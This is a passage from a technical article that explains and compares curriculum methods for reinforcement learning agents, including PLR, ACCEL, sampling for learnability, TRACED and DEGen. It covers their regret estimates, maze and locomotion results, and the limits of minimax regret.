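| REPAIRED | Learned, rewarded for regret | Replays high-scoring levels |

A learned generator changes only through many small updates, so it adapts slowly when the student improves, whereas a curator can switch to a different stored level in the next episode.

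The paper replaced PLR's original score with estimates of regret and stopped the student from learning on new levels. In this version, *robust PLR*, the student plays each new random level once so that the curator can score it, but updates its policy only on replayed levels. When half the episodes are on new levels, the student learns from only the other half.

### Why training on less data can help

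If the student learns from both teachers, it optimizes for the mixture of their levels, so random levels can pull it away from the minimax-regret policy. The paper proves this with a small example, simplified here.

Suppose there are two special levels and many ordinary ones. Each special level has a policy that earns 1 there but 0 in the other, and the student can't tell the two levels apart. A specialist student therefore picks one of these policies at random and averages 0.50 in each special level, but it earns 0 in ordinary levels. A generalist student earns 0.26 in every level, which is the highest possible score in an ordinary level.

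| Student | Special levels | Ordinary levels | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0.50 | 0 | **0.50** |
| Generalist | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.74 |

The special levels have the highest regret for both students, so a regret-maximizing curator supplies only those. If half the training levels come from the curator and half from the random generator, the specialist averages 0.25 and the generalist 0.26, so training favours the generalist even though its worst-case regret is higher. If the student learns only from the curator's levels, the specialist averages 0.50 and the generalist 0.26, so training favours the specialist.

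The general result is a bound. Let r be the share of training levels that come straight from the random generator. At equilibrium, the student's worst regret is above the lowest achievable value by at most

2 × r × (highest possible return − lowest possible return)

The paper writes r as 1 − p, and its remark that p should be set to 0 is a mistake. With returns between 0 and 1, regret can't exceed 1, so the bound of 1 at r = 0.5 guarantees nothing. At r = 0.1, the bound is 0.2. Robust PLR sets r to 0, and at equilibrium its student has a minimax-regret policy.

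### What the guarantee assumes

As with PAIRED, the theorem applies only at equilibrium. It also assumes that the curator has access to the true regret of every level in Θ and always supplies a level with the highest regret.

In practice, the curator chooses from a buffer of 4,000 randomly generated mazes, which it ranks by estimated regret. With ρ at 0.3, as in the maze experiments, it also chooses 30% of its replays by staleness alone. Those levels scored well enough to enter the buffer, so they probably do less harm than new random ones would. But the theorem doesn't cover them, and the evidence for robust PLR is mainly experimental.

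### Replay against the other teachers

In the main comparison, students trained with each method for 250 million steps on mazes with up to 25 walls, then were tested on eight unfamiliar kinds of maze. In the second, they trained for 5 million steps in the racing simulator where PAIRED had failed, then were tested on the 20 Formula 1 tracks. Both comparisons used ten runs per method.

| Method | Average return, mazes | Average return, racing |
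|---|---|---|
| Return-minimizing adversary | 0.0 | not tested |
| PAIRED | 0.2 | 19 |
| Domain randomization | 0.4 | 341 |
| REPAIRED | 0.4 | 293 |
| PLR | 0.5 | 408 |
| Robust PLR | **0.6** | **534** |

The racing result is stronger than the maze result. Robust PLR beat ordinary PLR by 126 points with half as many policy updates, a highly significant difference. It also beat the best published agent for the simulator, which scored 477 in its only available run after training for more than 400 times as many steps. In the mazes, the gap between 0.5 and 0.6 is about the size of the standard errors. It became significant only when robust PLR trained for 500 million steps, which gave it as many policy updates as PLR and raised its average to 0.7.

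Adding replay to PAIRED helped a lot in both settings, but not enough to beat plain randomization. A random generator with a good curator did better than a learned generator with the same kind of curator.

The choice of 25 walls affects the results. With 50, random mazes contain plenty of structure, and after 500 million steps both randomization and the replay methods solved nearly all the test mazes, while PAIRED did worse than randomization. According to the paper, Dennis and colleagues had allowed PAIRED 50 walls in 2020 but their randomization baseline only 25. Some of PAIRED's original advantage in Labyrinth and Maze may therefore have come from the extra walls.

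Replay was also slower than randomization. On one graphics card, 250 million steps took about 40 hours with randomization, 100 with PLR and 160 with PAIRED. In the time PLR took, an agent trained with randomization could have taken about 2.5 times as many steps.

### ACCEL: editing what worked

PLR can replay a useful maze but can't build on it, because each new maze is an independent draw. In *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022) added an editing step and called the result Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels (ACCEL).

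1. In 20% of rounds, the generator supplies an empty room with a start and a goal. The student plays it without learning, and the room enters the buffer if its score is high enough.
2. In the other 80%, the student replays a stored maze and learns from it.
3. After each replay, ACCEL makes five random edits to a copy of that maze. An edit adds a wall, removes one or moves the goal.
4. The student plays the edited copy without learning, and the copy enters the buffer if its score is high enough.

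Unlike POET, ACCEL trains a single student and uses estimated regret in place of hand-set score limits.

Parker-Holder and colleagues assume that regret varies smoothly, so that a small edit to a high-regret level usually gives another high-regret level. This assumption often fails in mazes, where one wall placed in a corridor's only gap can cut off the goal and reduce the regret to zero. But ACCEL discards low-scoring copies after a single trial, so it can tolerate many bad edits as long as a few are good.

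Editing also makes rare structures easier to reach. A random draw has to get all 25 tiles of the four-room layout right at once. Editing could build it from an empty room in five rounds of five edits in the best case. A real run would need far more rounds because most edits would change other tiles, but ACCEL can keep a half-built version if that version itself has a high score.

### One maze through several edits

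This invented example uses the maze reward from earlier and assumes that ACCEL knows the true regret. At the start of training, the student often fails even in an empty room, so the room enters the buffer. The student soon masters the room, but by then ACCEL has edited it.

| Maze | Shortest route | Success rate | Best return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 10 steps | 100% | 0.92 | 0 |
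| Edit 1: short wall between start and goal | 14 steps | 50% | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| Edit 2a: as 1, plus a wall in a far corner | 14 steps | 50% | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| Edit 2b: as 1, but the detour is sealed | none | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Edit 2c: as 1, but the wall is longer | 20 steps | 20% | 0.84 | **0.67** |

We assume for the success rates that the student takes the shortest route whenever it succeeds. ACCEL keeps 2a and 2c and drops 2b. As the student practises on them, it learns to walk around obstacles and the regret in all these mazes falls, so only harder copies will then score well.

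Parker-Holder and colleagues traced one maze through 63 generations of edits. They tested it on four copies of the student, saved after 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000 training updates. All four could solve generation 27, though the earliest copy had the highest regret score there, which suggests it had the most left to learn. At generation 63, only the two latest copies earned a high return.

Edits also produce similar levels that can require different routes. In one family of three mazes, the student's first view is nearly the same in all three. In one maze it can reach the goal by going up or left, in another the goal is to the left, and in the third the way left is blocked. A student that has memorized a single route will fail in at least one of them.

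### Mazes, lava and rough ground

Parker-Holder and colleagues tested ACCEL in three environments. The first was the maze, where the random generator placed between 0 and 60 walls. The second was a 7 by 7 grid built in MiniHack, a toolkit for making small game levels, where touching lava ends the episode with no reward. The third was BipedalWalker, from the POET experiments, with eight parameters for stumps, stairs, gaps and rough ground. The table gives the average success rate on 12 test mazes, the average score on grids with ten lava tiles, and the average return over six test terrains.

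| Method | Mazes | Lava grid | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return-minimizing adversary | 5% | 0.05 | −6 |
| PAIRED | 39% | 0.12 | −3 |
| Domain randomization | 62% | 0.33 | 61 |
| Robust PLR | 71% | 0.30 | 103 |
| ACCEL from random levels | 88% | not tested | 141 |
| ACCEL from simple levels | **90%** | **0.49** | **203** |

The maze and lava figures come from five runs per method and the walker figures from ten. Starting with simple levels mattered little in the mazes but a lot for the walker. Many random terrains are far too hard for a walker early in training, which may learn to stand still to avoid the penalty for falling. On a standard obstacle course, ACCEL's walker had an average score of 236, while an identical agent trained directly on that course for a billion steps reached 239.

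The students could also solve some mazes much larger than those they had trained on. On grids of 51 by 51 tiles, ACCEL's students succeeded 53% of the time and robust PLR's 25%, while the other methods' students failed. The successful students roughly followed the left-hand wall, which works in any maze whose walls are all connected. On grids of 101 by 101, ACCEL's students succeeded only 8% of the time, compared with 4% for both PLR and randomization.

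An ablation in the mazes supports the editing step itself. After half the usual training, the success rate was 79% with random edits, 74% with a network trained to make high-scoring edits, and 58% when extra random levels replaced the edits. As with PAIRED, learning to design levels brought no benefit over random changes and selection. (The lava result is weaker evidence for random edits, because the paper's list of settings names the trained editor for that experiment.)

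ACCEL's comparison with randomization is less fair than its comparison with PLR. Parker-Holder and colleagues gave all three methods the same number of policy updates in the mazes, but ACCEL and PLR also simulate episodes that they don't learn from. ACCEL used 369 million steps and PLR used 327 million, while randomization would have used only about 164 million with the same settings. The maze figures for PAIRED and the return-minimizing adversary came from the earlier replay paper.

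ACCEL trained its walker on one graphics card for 2.07 billion steps, less than 0.5% of POET's total (the paper's introduction says 0.05%). In a version with five terrain parameters, ACCEL's buffer filled with increasingly extreme terrain by the POET paper's thresholds, but the student solved only 12% of new terrains in the most extreme category, compared with 1% for PLR. On six terrains modelled on ones that POET had solved, the student's average success rate ranged from 0% to 12%. POET had solved each of these with a specialist on one fixed version of the terrain, while ACCEL's single student faced a new version every time.

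### How the results have held up

Coward, Beukman and Foerster (2024) rewrote these methods for graphics cards in *JaxUED*, and randomization did much better than before. The table shows average success rates on a shared set of test mazes. Their own experiments used ten runs per method.

| Implementation | Randomization | PLR | Robust PLR | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original code, up to 60 walls | 62% | not reported | 71% | 75% |
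| JaxUED, up to 60 walls | 69% | 72% | 66% | 72% |
| JaxUED, up to 25 walls | 54% | 47% | 46% | not reported |

The standard deviations in the JaxUED rows are between 5 and 12 points, so the 60-wall results don't show that any method is better than the others. With 25 walls, the setting in which replay had looked best in 2021, randomization had the highest average.

Part of the reason may be that Coward and colleagues gave every method the same number of simulation steps, except ACCEL, which used more. They also changed how randomization handles unfinished episodes. Earlier code ran for a fixed number of steps, then dropped any unfinished episodes and moved to a new batch of levels. Their code finishes each episode before drawing a new level. They didn't test how much this change contributed. Runs took between 1 and 1.7 hours for every method, so replay's extra running time came mostly from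 how it was implemented.

In the most recent comparison, *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026) switched to simulated four-legged robots. They trained five robots with 14 methods, five runs each, on terrain with eight parameters. One control method, "easy randomization", reduced every random terrain to a tenth of its difficulty. Another method, standard in robotics, moved each robot to harder or easier versions of its terrain depending on how well it had just done. The table gives success rates for two of the robots on random terrain at a quarter of full difficulty and on structured terrain, such as staircases and trenches, that no method had trained on.

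| Method | Go1, random | Go1, structured | Barkour, random | Barkour, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomization, full range | 35% | 30% | 21% | 22% |
| Easy randomization | 62% | 39% | 60% | 28% |
| PAIRED | 29% | 37% | 23% | 27% |
| Robust PLR | 46% | 38% | 34% | 37% |
| ACCEL | 54% | 45% | 55% | 38% |
| Robotics curriculum | **62%** | **46%** | **60%** | **43%** |

On random terrain, easy randomization, which uses no selection, did at least as well as ACCEL, so much of ACCEL's advantage over full-range randomization could come from its easy start. The test somewhat favours easy randomization, because terrain at a quarter of full difficulty is close to what it trained on. On structured terrain, ACCEL was ahead by 6 and 10 points, which suggests that selection and editing contribute something. But the hand-designed robotics curriculum matched or beat ACCEL in all four columns. On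 a third robot, Spot, the 14 methods were within 4 points of one another on random terrain. Gilewicz and colleagues found no method that was among the best on every robot and kind of terrain.

### What the search cannot reach

PLR can store only levels that its generator draws. A run of 250 million steps that spends half of them on new mazes, at 250 steps each, examines about 500,000 mazes. By the earlier estimate, one in 66,000 mazes with 50 walls contains a full-length wall with a single gap, so the run would find a handful. With 25 walls, fewer than one in 70 million mazes has such a wall, and the run would almost certainly find none. In neither case would the run find the four-room layout, however high its regret.

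*Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) replaces the generator with a neural network that predicts what happens next in the environment. It trains the student inside this learned model and uses PLR to choose which starting states to replay and for how many steps. The student can still practise only in situations the model can generate.

ACCEL can find levels beyond those its generator produces, but only if the intermediate levels also score well. If a structure becomes difficult only when its last wall is in place, its unfinished versions have low regret and ACCEL discards them. The buffer can also fill with variants of the same few levels. In the lava grid, Parker-Holder and colleagues compared a 4,000-level buffer that received no new random levels with a 10,000-level buffer that received them 10% of the time. In the smaller buffer, descendants of just ten starting levels made up a much larger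 share of the top levels, and the student trained on it did worse in tests. The researchers expect ACCEL to need some direct reward for diversity in larger level spaces.

Starting with simple levels isn't always possible either. In hide-and-seek, for example, a level that is easy for the player may take a lot of designing, so an empty room would be the wrong starting level.

Edits can change only the parameters that the designer provides. In the five-parameter version of the walker, the terrain generator had no stairs, so edits could not add them. ACCEL's student solved 44% of tests with stumps, 61% with gaps and 73% with rough ground, but only 12% with stairs. Stairs are probably harder anyway, since ACCEL's students also earned their lowest returns on stairs when training included them. In the mazes, edits can move the goal as well as the walls, which affects whether the buffer ever contains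 a maze that reveals that a student is pursuing the wrong goal.

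## How well regret can be estimated

Outside simple mazes, the best possible return in a level is seldom known, so a teacher has to estimate regret. PAIRED gets its estimate from a second student. The replay methods have only one student and estimate regret from its past episodes and its *value network*, which predicts the return from the current position.

### Two substitutes for regret

*Positive value loss* measures how much better an episode went than the value network predicted. Let v(o_t) be the prediction at step t and r_t the reward. The error in that prediction, judged one step later, is

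δ_t = r_t + γ v(o_{t+1}) − v(o_t)

and the score for an episode of T steps is

PVL = (1/T) × Σ_t max(0, Σ_{k≥t} (γλ)^(k−t) δ_k)

The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much weight the inner sum gives to later steps. At λ = 1 the intermediate predictions cancel out, leaving the student's actual return from step t onwards minus v(o_t). PLR's original score averaged the absolute values of these sums. Positive value loss counts only the positive ones, because an unusually good episode suggests that the student could do better than it usually does.

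*Maximum Monte Carlo* compares the predictions with R_max, the highest return the student has ever earned in the level:

MaxMC = (1/T) × Σ_t (R_max − v(o_t))

The student's best past episode stands in for the best possible return, and the predictions stand in for its average return.

The table gives both scores for some invented levels. For simplicity, it uses only the prediction at the start of each episode and averages positive value loss over many episodes.

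| Level | Student's return | Prediction | True regret | PVL | MaxMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | always 0.92 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mastered, but prediction too low | always 0.92 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Solved half the time | 0.92 or 0 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Decided by a coin toss | 0.92 or 0 | 0.46 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Always solved by a slow route | always 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0 | 0 |
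| Solvable but never solved | always 0 | 0 | 0.48 | 0 | 0 |

Maximum Monte Carlo equals the true regret for the level that the student solves half the time. But both scores are 0 in the last two rows, where regret is highest. The student has never done better than usual on those levels, so its episodes don't show that a better return is possible. PAIRED misses regret for the same reason when both of its students fail.

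Chance causes the opposite error, making a level look useful when it isn't. In the coin-toss level, no policy can have an expected return above 0.46, so the student has nothing to learn. But its returns and predictions are identical to those in the level it solves half the time, so each score is the same for both levels. A poor value network can also make a mastered level look useful, as in the second row.

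### What the replay methods had been replaying

*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) compared the two scores with the student's success rate p and with *learnability*, defined as p(1−p). Learnability is 0 for levels the student always or never solves and peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5.

Their main test environment, JaxNav, simulates a wheeled robot that steers around obstacles using laser range readings. They took the best policy trained with PLR and maximum Monte Carlo, collected 2,500 random levels spread evenly across success rates, and scored each level. Maximum Monte Carlo did not correlate with learnability and had a slight positive correlation with success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it varied so much that many mastered levels also scored highly.

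The student has little regret in levels it nearly always solves, so a score that rises with success rate favours the wrong levels. This evidence about regret is indirect, because the best return in a JaxNav level is unknown, and it comes from one policy in one environment. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the value network predicts poorly because the robot sees little of the map. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* offers another explanation, that both scores can be high only when returns are high, which biases them towards levels the student already solves.

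Rutherford and colleagues also measured what the level buffers contained, averaged over training and three runs per method.

| Levels | Mean learnability | Mean success rate | Median success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLR buffer, positive value loss | 0.01 | 85% | 96% |
| PLR buffer, maximum Monte Carlo | 0.02 | 84% | 98% |
| ACCEL buffer, maximum Monte Carlo | 0.01 | 97% | 100% |
| Random levels | 0.01 | 69% | 99% |
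| Random levels selected for learnability | **0.22** | 59% | 61% |

The PLR buffers had a higher mean success rate than the random levels but almost the same median. This suggests that the scores filtered out many impossible levels but kept ones the student had already mastered. The student spent much of its training on levels it could already solve.

### Sampling for learnability

Rutherford and colleagues' method, *sampling for learnability*, selects levels by p(1−p) instead of estimated regret. In the mazes, it repeats four steps.

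1. Draw 25,000 random mazes.
2. Run the current student in each maze for 2,000 steps without learning, and record its success rate.
3. Keep the 1,000 mazes with the highest learnability.
4. Train for 100 updates, taking half the mazes from this set and half at random.

Rutherford and colleagues justify the score p(1−p) as the chance of a success to learn from, p, multiplied by the room left for improvement, 1−p. A simple model gives the same formula if a single network weight w determines the success rate through p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). The slope of p with respect to w is then p(1−p), so a small increase in w raises the success rate most when p is 0.5. Researchers have since used the same score to choose training problems for language models.

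If success earns 1 and some policy always solves the level, regret is 1−p, and learnability is regret multiplied by p.

| Success rate p | Regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | **1** | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | **0.25** |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The regret-maximizing teacher in the earlier example kept supplying an 80-step maze that the student never solved, and the extra factor of p prevents this. That maze has a learnability of 0, while the 10-step maze that the student solves half the time has a learnability of 0.25, so the student practises where it can make progress.

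Measuring p takes many episodes per level, but simulators that run on graphics cards can run thousands of levels at once. In the mazes, scoring took 2.2 seconds for every 35 seconds of training. With a slow simulator, scoring could take too long to be practical.

### Testing on each method's worst levels

Earlier papers mostly tested students on a few hand-built levels. Rutherford and colleagues propose a different test, arguing that such levels are arbitrary and don't test the main claim of regret-based training, that it makes students robust in the worst solvable cases.

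1. Draw 10,000 random levels and discard any that are unsolvable, replacing them with new ones.
2. Run the student for ten episodes in each level.
3. Take the α% of levels with the lowest success rates.
4. Run the student again on those levels and report its average success rate.

With α = 1, the result is the student's average on its own 100 worst levels. The second run matters because some levels land in the worst group through bad luck, so reusing the first results would understate the student's performance. Finance uses the same kind of measure, called *conditional value at risk*, for the average loss in the worst cases.

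The test covers only the worst levels in a random sample. A rare structure such as the four-room maze would probably not appear among 10,000 random mazes, so a good result doesn't bound regret over the whole level space.

Sampling for learnability was the most robust method in both the mazes and JaxNav, with ten runs per method in each. In the mazes, most methods did about equally well on the hand-built levels and differed only on the worst random levels. Those differences largely disappeared with at most 30 walls instead of 60.

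In JaxNav, one other method matched it, an idealized teacher that drew only solvable levels and scored them by 1−p, which is close to true regret. When the teacher could also draw unsolvable levels, it did badly, because those levels have a success rate of 0 and therefore got the highest score. This suggests that regret was a good criterion in JaxNav and that the problem was in the estimates. Using learnability as the score in PLR and ACCEL also improved them, which supports the same conclusion.

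Learnability, p(1−p), excludes the levels that the student always or never solves, but its ranking of the remaining levels also matters. Rutherford and colleagues tested a version that treated all the remaining levels equally. It beat the existing methods in JaxNav and in XLand-Minigrid, a grid world where the rules and goals vary as well as the layout, but it did worse than p(1−p) in both. A score that favoured low success rates, as regret does, matched p(1−p) in JaxNav but did poorly in XLand-Minigrid. A score that favoured high success rates came close to p(1−p) in XLand-Minigrid but did much worse in JaxNav.

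### A tuned random baseline

Rutherford and colleagues gave domain randomization an unusually good chance to perform well. For JaxNav, they tuned the student's learning algorithm on random levels, the kind domain randomization trains on. They then kept those settings for every method and tuned only what was specific to each. They used 90 tuning runs for PLR, 270 for ACCEL, and 60 for sampling for learnability.

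With these settings, all the methods had similar average success rates over the full random distribution in single-robot JaxNav. With four robots on the map, neither PLR nor ACCEL did better than randomization. Coward and colleagues had already found a similar result in mazes, where better-implemented randomization erased most of the reported advantage of replay. An early lead over randomization may therefore reflect the baseline's settings as much as the curriculum.

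Sampling for learnability did better than the other methods with four robots. The settings were tuned on random levels, which could put the other methods at a disadvantage, but sampling for learnability used the same settings. Every method in that comparison got the same number of updates, but not the same computing time. On one graphics card, a run took about 25 hours with sampling for learnability and 18 with ACCEL, so extra computation may explain some of the gain.

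### What learnability gives up

Choosing levels by learnability removes the worst-case guarantee. Suppose the student always solves nine of ten solvable levels and never solves the tenth. Learnability is 0 in all ten, so it gives the tenth no priority. Training can settle in this state, with a worst-case regret of 1. A teacher rewarded for true regret would supply the tenth level every time, although this would help only if the student occasionally solved it.

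The game-theoretic argument for minimax regret also no longer applies, because it holds only when the teacher gains exactly what the student loses. If the student's success rate in a level rises from 0.1 to 0.5, both the student's return and the teacher's learnability score increase.

Measurement error adds to the problem. If the student solves a level 10% of the time, it fails eight test episodes in a row with probability 0.43. The level then gets a score of 0, just like an impossible one. The student may still encounter such levels among the random ones in the training mix.

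Learnability is also defined only for episodes that end in success or failure, and Rutherford and colleagues restrict it to deterministic environments. In the coin-toss level, learnability would be 0.25, its highest possible value, even though there is nothing to learn.

### A teacher with a convergence proof

Neither PAIRED nor robust PLR is sure to reach the equilibrium its guarantee requires. In *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) modified the game so that they could prove convergence, although to a weaker kind of solution.

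Their teacher has a fixed list of N levels and chooses a probability y_i for each one. The game is

min over π of max over y of [Σ_i y_i Regret(π, θ_i) + η H(y)]

where H(y) = −Σ_i y_i ln y_i is the entropy of the teacher's choice and η sets how much it counts. Without the entropy term, the teacher would put all the probability on the level with the highest regret, and a tiny change in the student could make it switch to a completely different level. With the term, the best probabilities are proportional to e^(Regret/η) and change smoothly. For three levels with regrets of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and η = 0.1, they are 72%, 27% and 1%.

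The teacher also learns much faster than the student, so its probabilities stay close to the best ones for the current student. Under these conditions, Monette and colleagues prove that training will at some point produce a policy that no small change to the network's weights can noticeably improve. The proof assumes, among other things, that the student's network is smooth, and that the student gives every action, and the teacher every level, some minimum probability.

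This falls short of a minimax-regret policy in several ways. A policy that small adjustments can't improve may still be far worse than a very different policy. Training may also produce the good policy partway through and then lose it, and the proof covers only the N levels on the list. The entropy term also changes the objective, so even the best policy for the changed objective can have a worst-case regret up to about η × ln N above the minimum. With the settings listed for the regret-based maze runs, η = 0.032 and 4,000 levels, that bound is 0.27.

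The version used in the main experiments differs from the one the theorem covers. It uses a standard learning algorithm and, in some environments, replaces low-scoring levels with new ones. For XLand-Minigrid, where the method improved most on earlier work, the listed value of η is 0, so the term the proof depends on was missing.

Monette and colleagues also extended learnability to tasks with more than two outcomes. They multiply the standard deviation of the student's returns in a level by a bell curve centred on the average return over all levels. They added the bell curve because the standard deviation alone was often high in levels where the student did very badly.

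The experiments, with ten runs per method, had mixed results on which score is best. In XLand-Minigrid, the new teacher clearly beat earlier methods when it used learnability, but not when it used positive value loss. In Craftax, a large survival game, the extended learnability score beat PLR with maximum Monte Carlo. Sampling for learnability did about as well with the same score, so the gain in Craftax probably came from the score rather than the new teacher.

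The mazes were the only environment where Monette and colleagues could compute true regret. On the worst solvable mazes, their teacher with true regret did much better than any other method, including the same teacher with learnability. This is the most direct evidence that using learnability instead of true regret loses some robustness, and that true regret is worth using when a designer can compute it.

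### Adding prediction errors

Cho, Im and colleagues (2025), in *TRACED*, kept ACCEL's editing loop and changed how it ranks levels. They argue that positive value loss leaves out part of regret, because a student may also choose badly when it misjudges what its actions will do. Their method therefore trains a second network to predict the next observation, and scores each episode by

PVL + a × average prediction error

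where a is a weight set by the designer.

The ranking also includes *co-learnability*, which is meant to measure whether practice in one level helps in others. After the student trains on a level, the method checks how much the scores of the next batch of replayed levels have fallen since their previous visits. The average drop is the level's co-learnability. But the student trains on several levels at once, and the formula gives them all the same credit. Cho and colleagues describe it as an approximation that takes less computation than measuring each level's own contribution.

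Prediction error is also an imperfect sign of regret. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that it becomes noisy in highly random environments. Even in a deterministic maze, the student can't know what lies beyond its 5 by 5 view, so a complicated maze may be hard to predict long after the student has learned to solve it.

They compared the methods on 12 test mazes, with ten runs each. The table shows average success rates.

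| Method | After 10,000 updates | After 20,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 23% | 41% |
| Robust PLR | 45% | 65% |
| ACCEL | 54% | 60% |
| TRACED | **66%** | not reported |

TRACED needed 10,000 updates to reach the performance that robust PLR reached in 20,000, and each update took only about 6% longer than one of ACCEL's. Cho and colleagues stopped training TRACED early because its success rates fluctuated in longer runs, and they saw the same fluctuation with ACCEL.

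The baselines may be weak. Cho and colleagues tuned TRACED's two new weights but mostly ran the other methods with default settings and half the usual number of parallel simulators. Parker-Holder and colleagues had reported about 90% for ACCEL and 62% for randomization after 20,000 updates. When Cho and colleagues restored the usual number of simulators, TRACED still led ACCEL 72% to 54% after 10,000 updates.

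It is unclear which part of TRACED is responsible. The paper gives two sets of results for removing each part, both with the same test mazes and number of updates, and the two sets disagree.

| Version | First set of results | Second set of results |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 70% | 70% |
| Prediction error only | 50% | 65% |
| Co-learnability only | 60% | 40% |

The full method comes out ahead in both sets, but they rank the two parts in opposite orders.

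### Scoring lost opportunities

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* points out that positive value loss favours levels where the student does better than the value network predicted, although in hard levels the student usually does worse. The paper replaces it with *maximised negative advantage*, which measures drops in the predicted return.

Suppose the predictions during an episode are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.2, and the student then fails, for a return of 0. Without discounting, the prediction of 0.7 is an estimate of the student's average return from that position under its own policy. If that estimate was accurate and the environment is deterministic, the best return in the level must be at least 0.7, so the student fell short of the best return by at least 0.7. Positive value loss at λ = 1 is 0 for the same episode, because the return was below every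 prediction.

In general, the method considers the n steps after step t and calculates

G_t(n) = max over j ≤ n of P_j − P_n

where P_j is the reward collected in the first j of those steps plus the predicted return from there on, both discounted back to step t. G_t(n) is the gap between the best prospect along the way and the prospect at the end. The score is a weighted average of these gaps over different values of n, averaged over the whole episode.

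An overoptimistic value network can make an impossible level appear to have positive regret. The method therefore sets the score to 0 for any level the student has never solved. This keeps impossible levels out, but the score again misses solvable levels that the student has not yet solved.

### Building the level during play

The same paper applies its score to DEGen, its teacher that starts with an empty maze plan and fills in tiles only when they come into the student's view. The teacher's reward for each choice is the part of the score that the student produces before the next choice. These rewards show which tiles caused trouble much more clearly than the single reward per maze that PAIRED's adversary gets. DEGen also makes no choices about tiles that the student never sees, because such choices would add noise to its training.

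The main test adds a key and a locked door to the maze. In most random mazes the student can ignore both, because another route leads to the goal. In a few, the door blocks the only route and the student has to fetch the key first. All the test mazes were of this rarer type, and each method had eight training runs.

On 13 by 13 mazes, DEGen did best and PLR with the new score came second, while PLR with either of the older scores did extremely poorly. The new score also improved PLR and ACCEL in ordinary mazes. All methods did worse on 17 by 17 and 21 by 21 mazes, but DEGen's lead over the replay methods grew. This fits the earlier argument about rare structures, which DEGen can learn to build.

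Sampling for learnability also did poorly with keys and doors. The paper suggests that looking only at whether an episode succeeded may not be enough. If a student solves a key maze once in 20 attempts, the maze's learnability is about 0.05, so thousands of ordinary mazes with success rates near 50% will rank above it. Maximised negative advantage can still rank it highly if the student often gets close to success and then loses the chance.

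DEGen takes about four times as long to train as PLR or ACCEL, but the paper compares methods after equal numbers of student updates. In ordinary mazes, the extra time did not improve final performance, which was similar to that of the replay methods with the new score. Using DEGen also requires knowing exactly which level parameters affect what the student sees next. These are simple to identify in a grid but much harder to identify for a robot's camera.

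### Who made the comparisons

*No Regrets*, the convergence paper and the DEGen paper share several authors, so their agreement that the older scores are poor is not independent confirmation. However, the overlap makes sampling for learnability's poor results in the key mazes more credible, because the paper that reports them shares three authors with the paper that introduced the method.

Cho and colleagues belong to a different group, but they were testing their own method, and their main experiments don't include sampling for learnability. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, also from a separate group, uses learnability to select levels for Craftax because of Rutherford and colleagues' findings. That choice shows that other researchers have adopted the score, but it doesn't test the score against true regret.

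## When some regret cannot be removed

Some levels cause regret that no amount of practice will remove. A teacher that selects levels for high regret keeps supplying them, so it can fill training with useless levels even if it computes the regret of every level exactly.

### Two levels that look the same

Some regret is unavoidable in the corridor with the goal hidden at one end if the student has time to try only one end. Suppose success earns 1 and failure earns 0. If the student goes left with probability p, its regret is 1 − p when the goal is on the left and p when it is on the right. The worst-case regret is the larger of these two values, and its minimum is 0.5, at p = 0.5.

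This is *irreducible regret*. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define it for any distribution Λ of levels as

min over π of E[θ ~ Λ] Regret(π, θ)

where π ranges over the policies the student can carry out with the information it gets. They prove that a policy's average regret is this amount plus its shortfall from the best single policy for Λ, and training can reduce only the shortfall. If the two levels are equally common, the irreducible regret is 0.5. If the reward lies on the left 80% of the time, a student that always goes left has an average regret of only 0.2. Once the student has adapted, a regret-maximizing teacher therefore does best by supplying both levels equally often.

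The reward in each of these coin-flip levels has a fixed location, and a policy that happens to go the right way earns 1. The regret of 0.5 is therefore real, and a better estimate won't lower it. In the earlier level decided by a coin toss, the true regret was 0 and only the estimates were wrong.

According to *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026), a paper from outside environment design, situations that look alike cause irreducible regret only if they also require conflicting actions. If walking forward is a best action in every maze that matches what the student has seen so far, the student loses nothing by not knowing which maze it is in.

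### How learning stops

The example also includes ordinary mazes that the student can easily tell apart from the coin-flip levels. The table compares two students that both guess at random in the coin-flip levels.

| Student | Regret, coin-flip levels | Regret, ordinary mazes | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre navigator | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Good navigator | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

Minimax regret ranks the two equally. A regret-maximizing teacher stops supplying ordinary mazes once the student's regret on them falls below 0.5, because the coin-flip levels then have the highest regret. The student then trains only on coin-flip levels, from which it can learn nothing more, and no longer sees the mazes where it could improve.

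*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) calls this *regret stagnation*. The guarantee still holds, since the student's worst regret is as low as possible. But many policies share that worst regret, and which one the student learns depends on chance and the network's starting weights.

Monette and colleagues cite this problem among their reasons for looking beyond regret when scoring levels. Learnability doesn't solve it, because a student that guesses at random succeeds half the time in each coin-flip level, which gives both levels the highest possible score. Making the teacher's choices more random doesn't help much either. Beukman and colleagues point out that the student would then see some ordinary mazes, but the teacher would still sample inefficiently.

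### Settling the worst levels first

Beukman and colleagues keep minimax regret but add a way to choose among policies that tie on it. Their objective, *Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret*, involves solving a series of games.

1. Find an equilibrium of the ordinary minimax-regret game.
2. Remove the levels that the teacher supplies at that equilibrium from its options.
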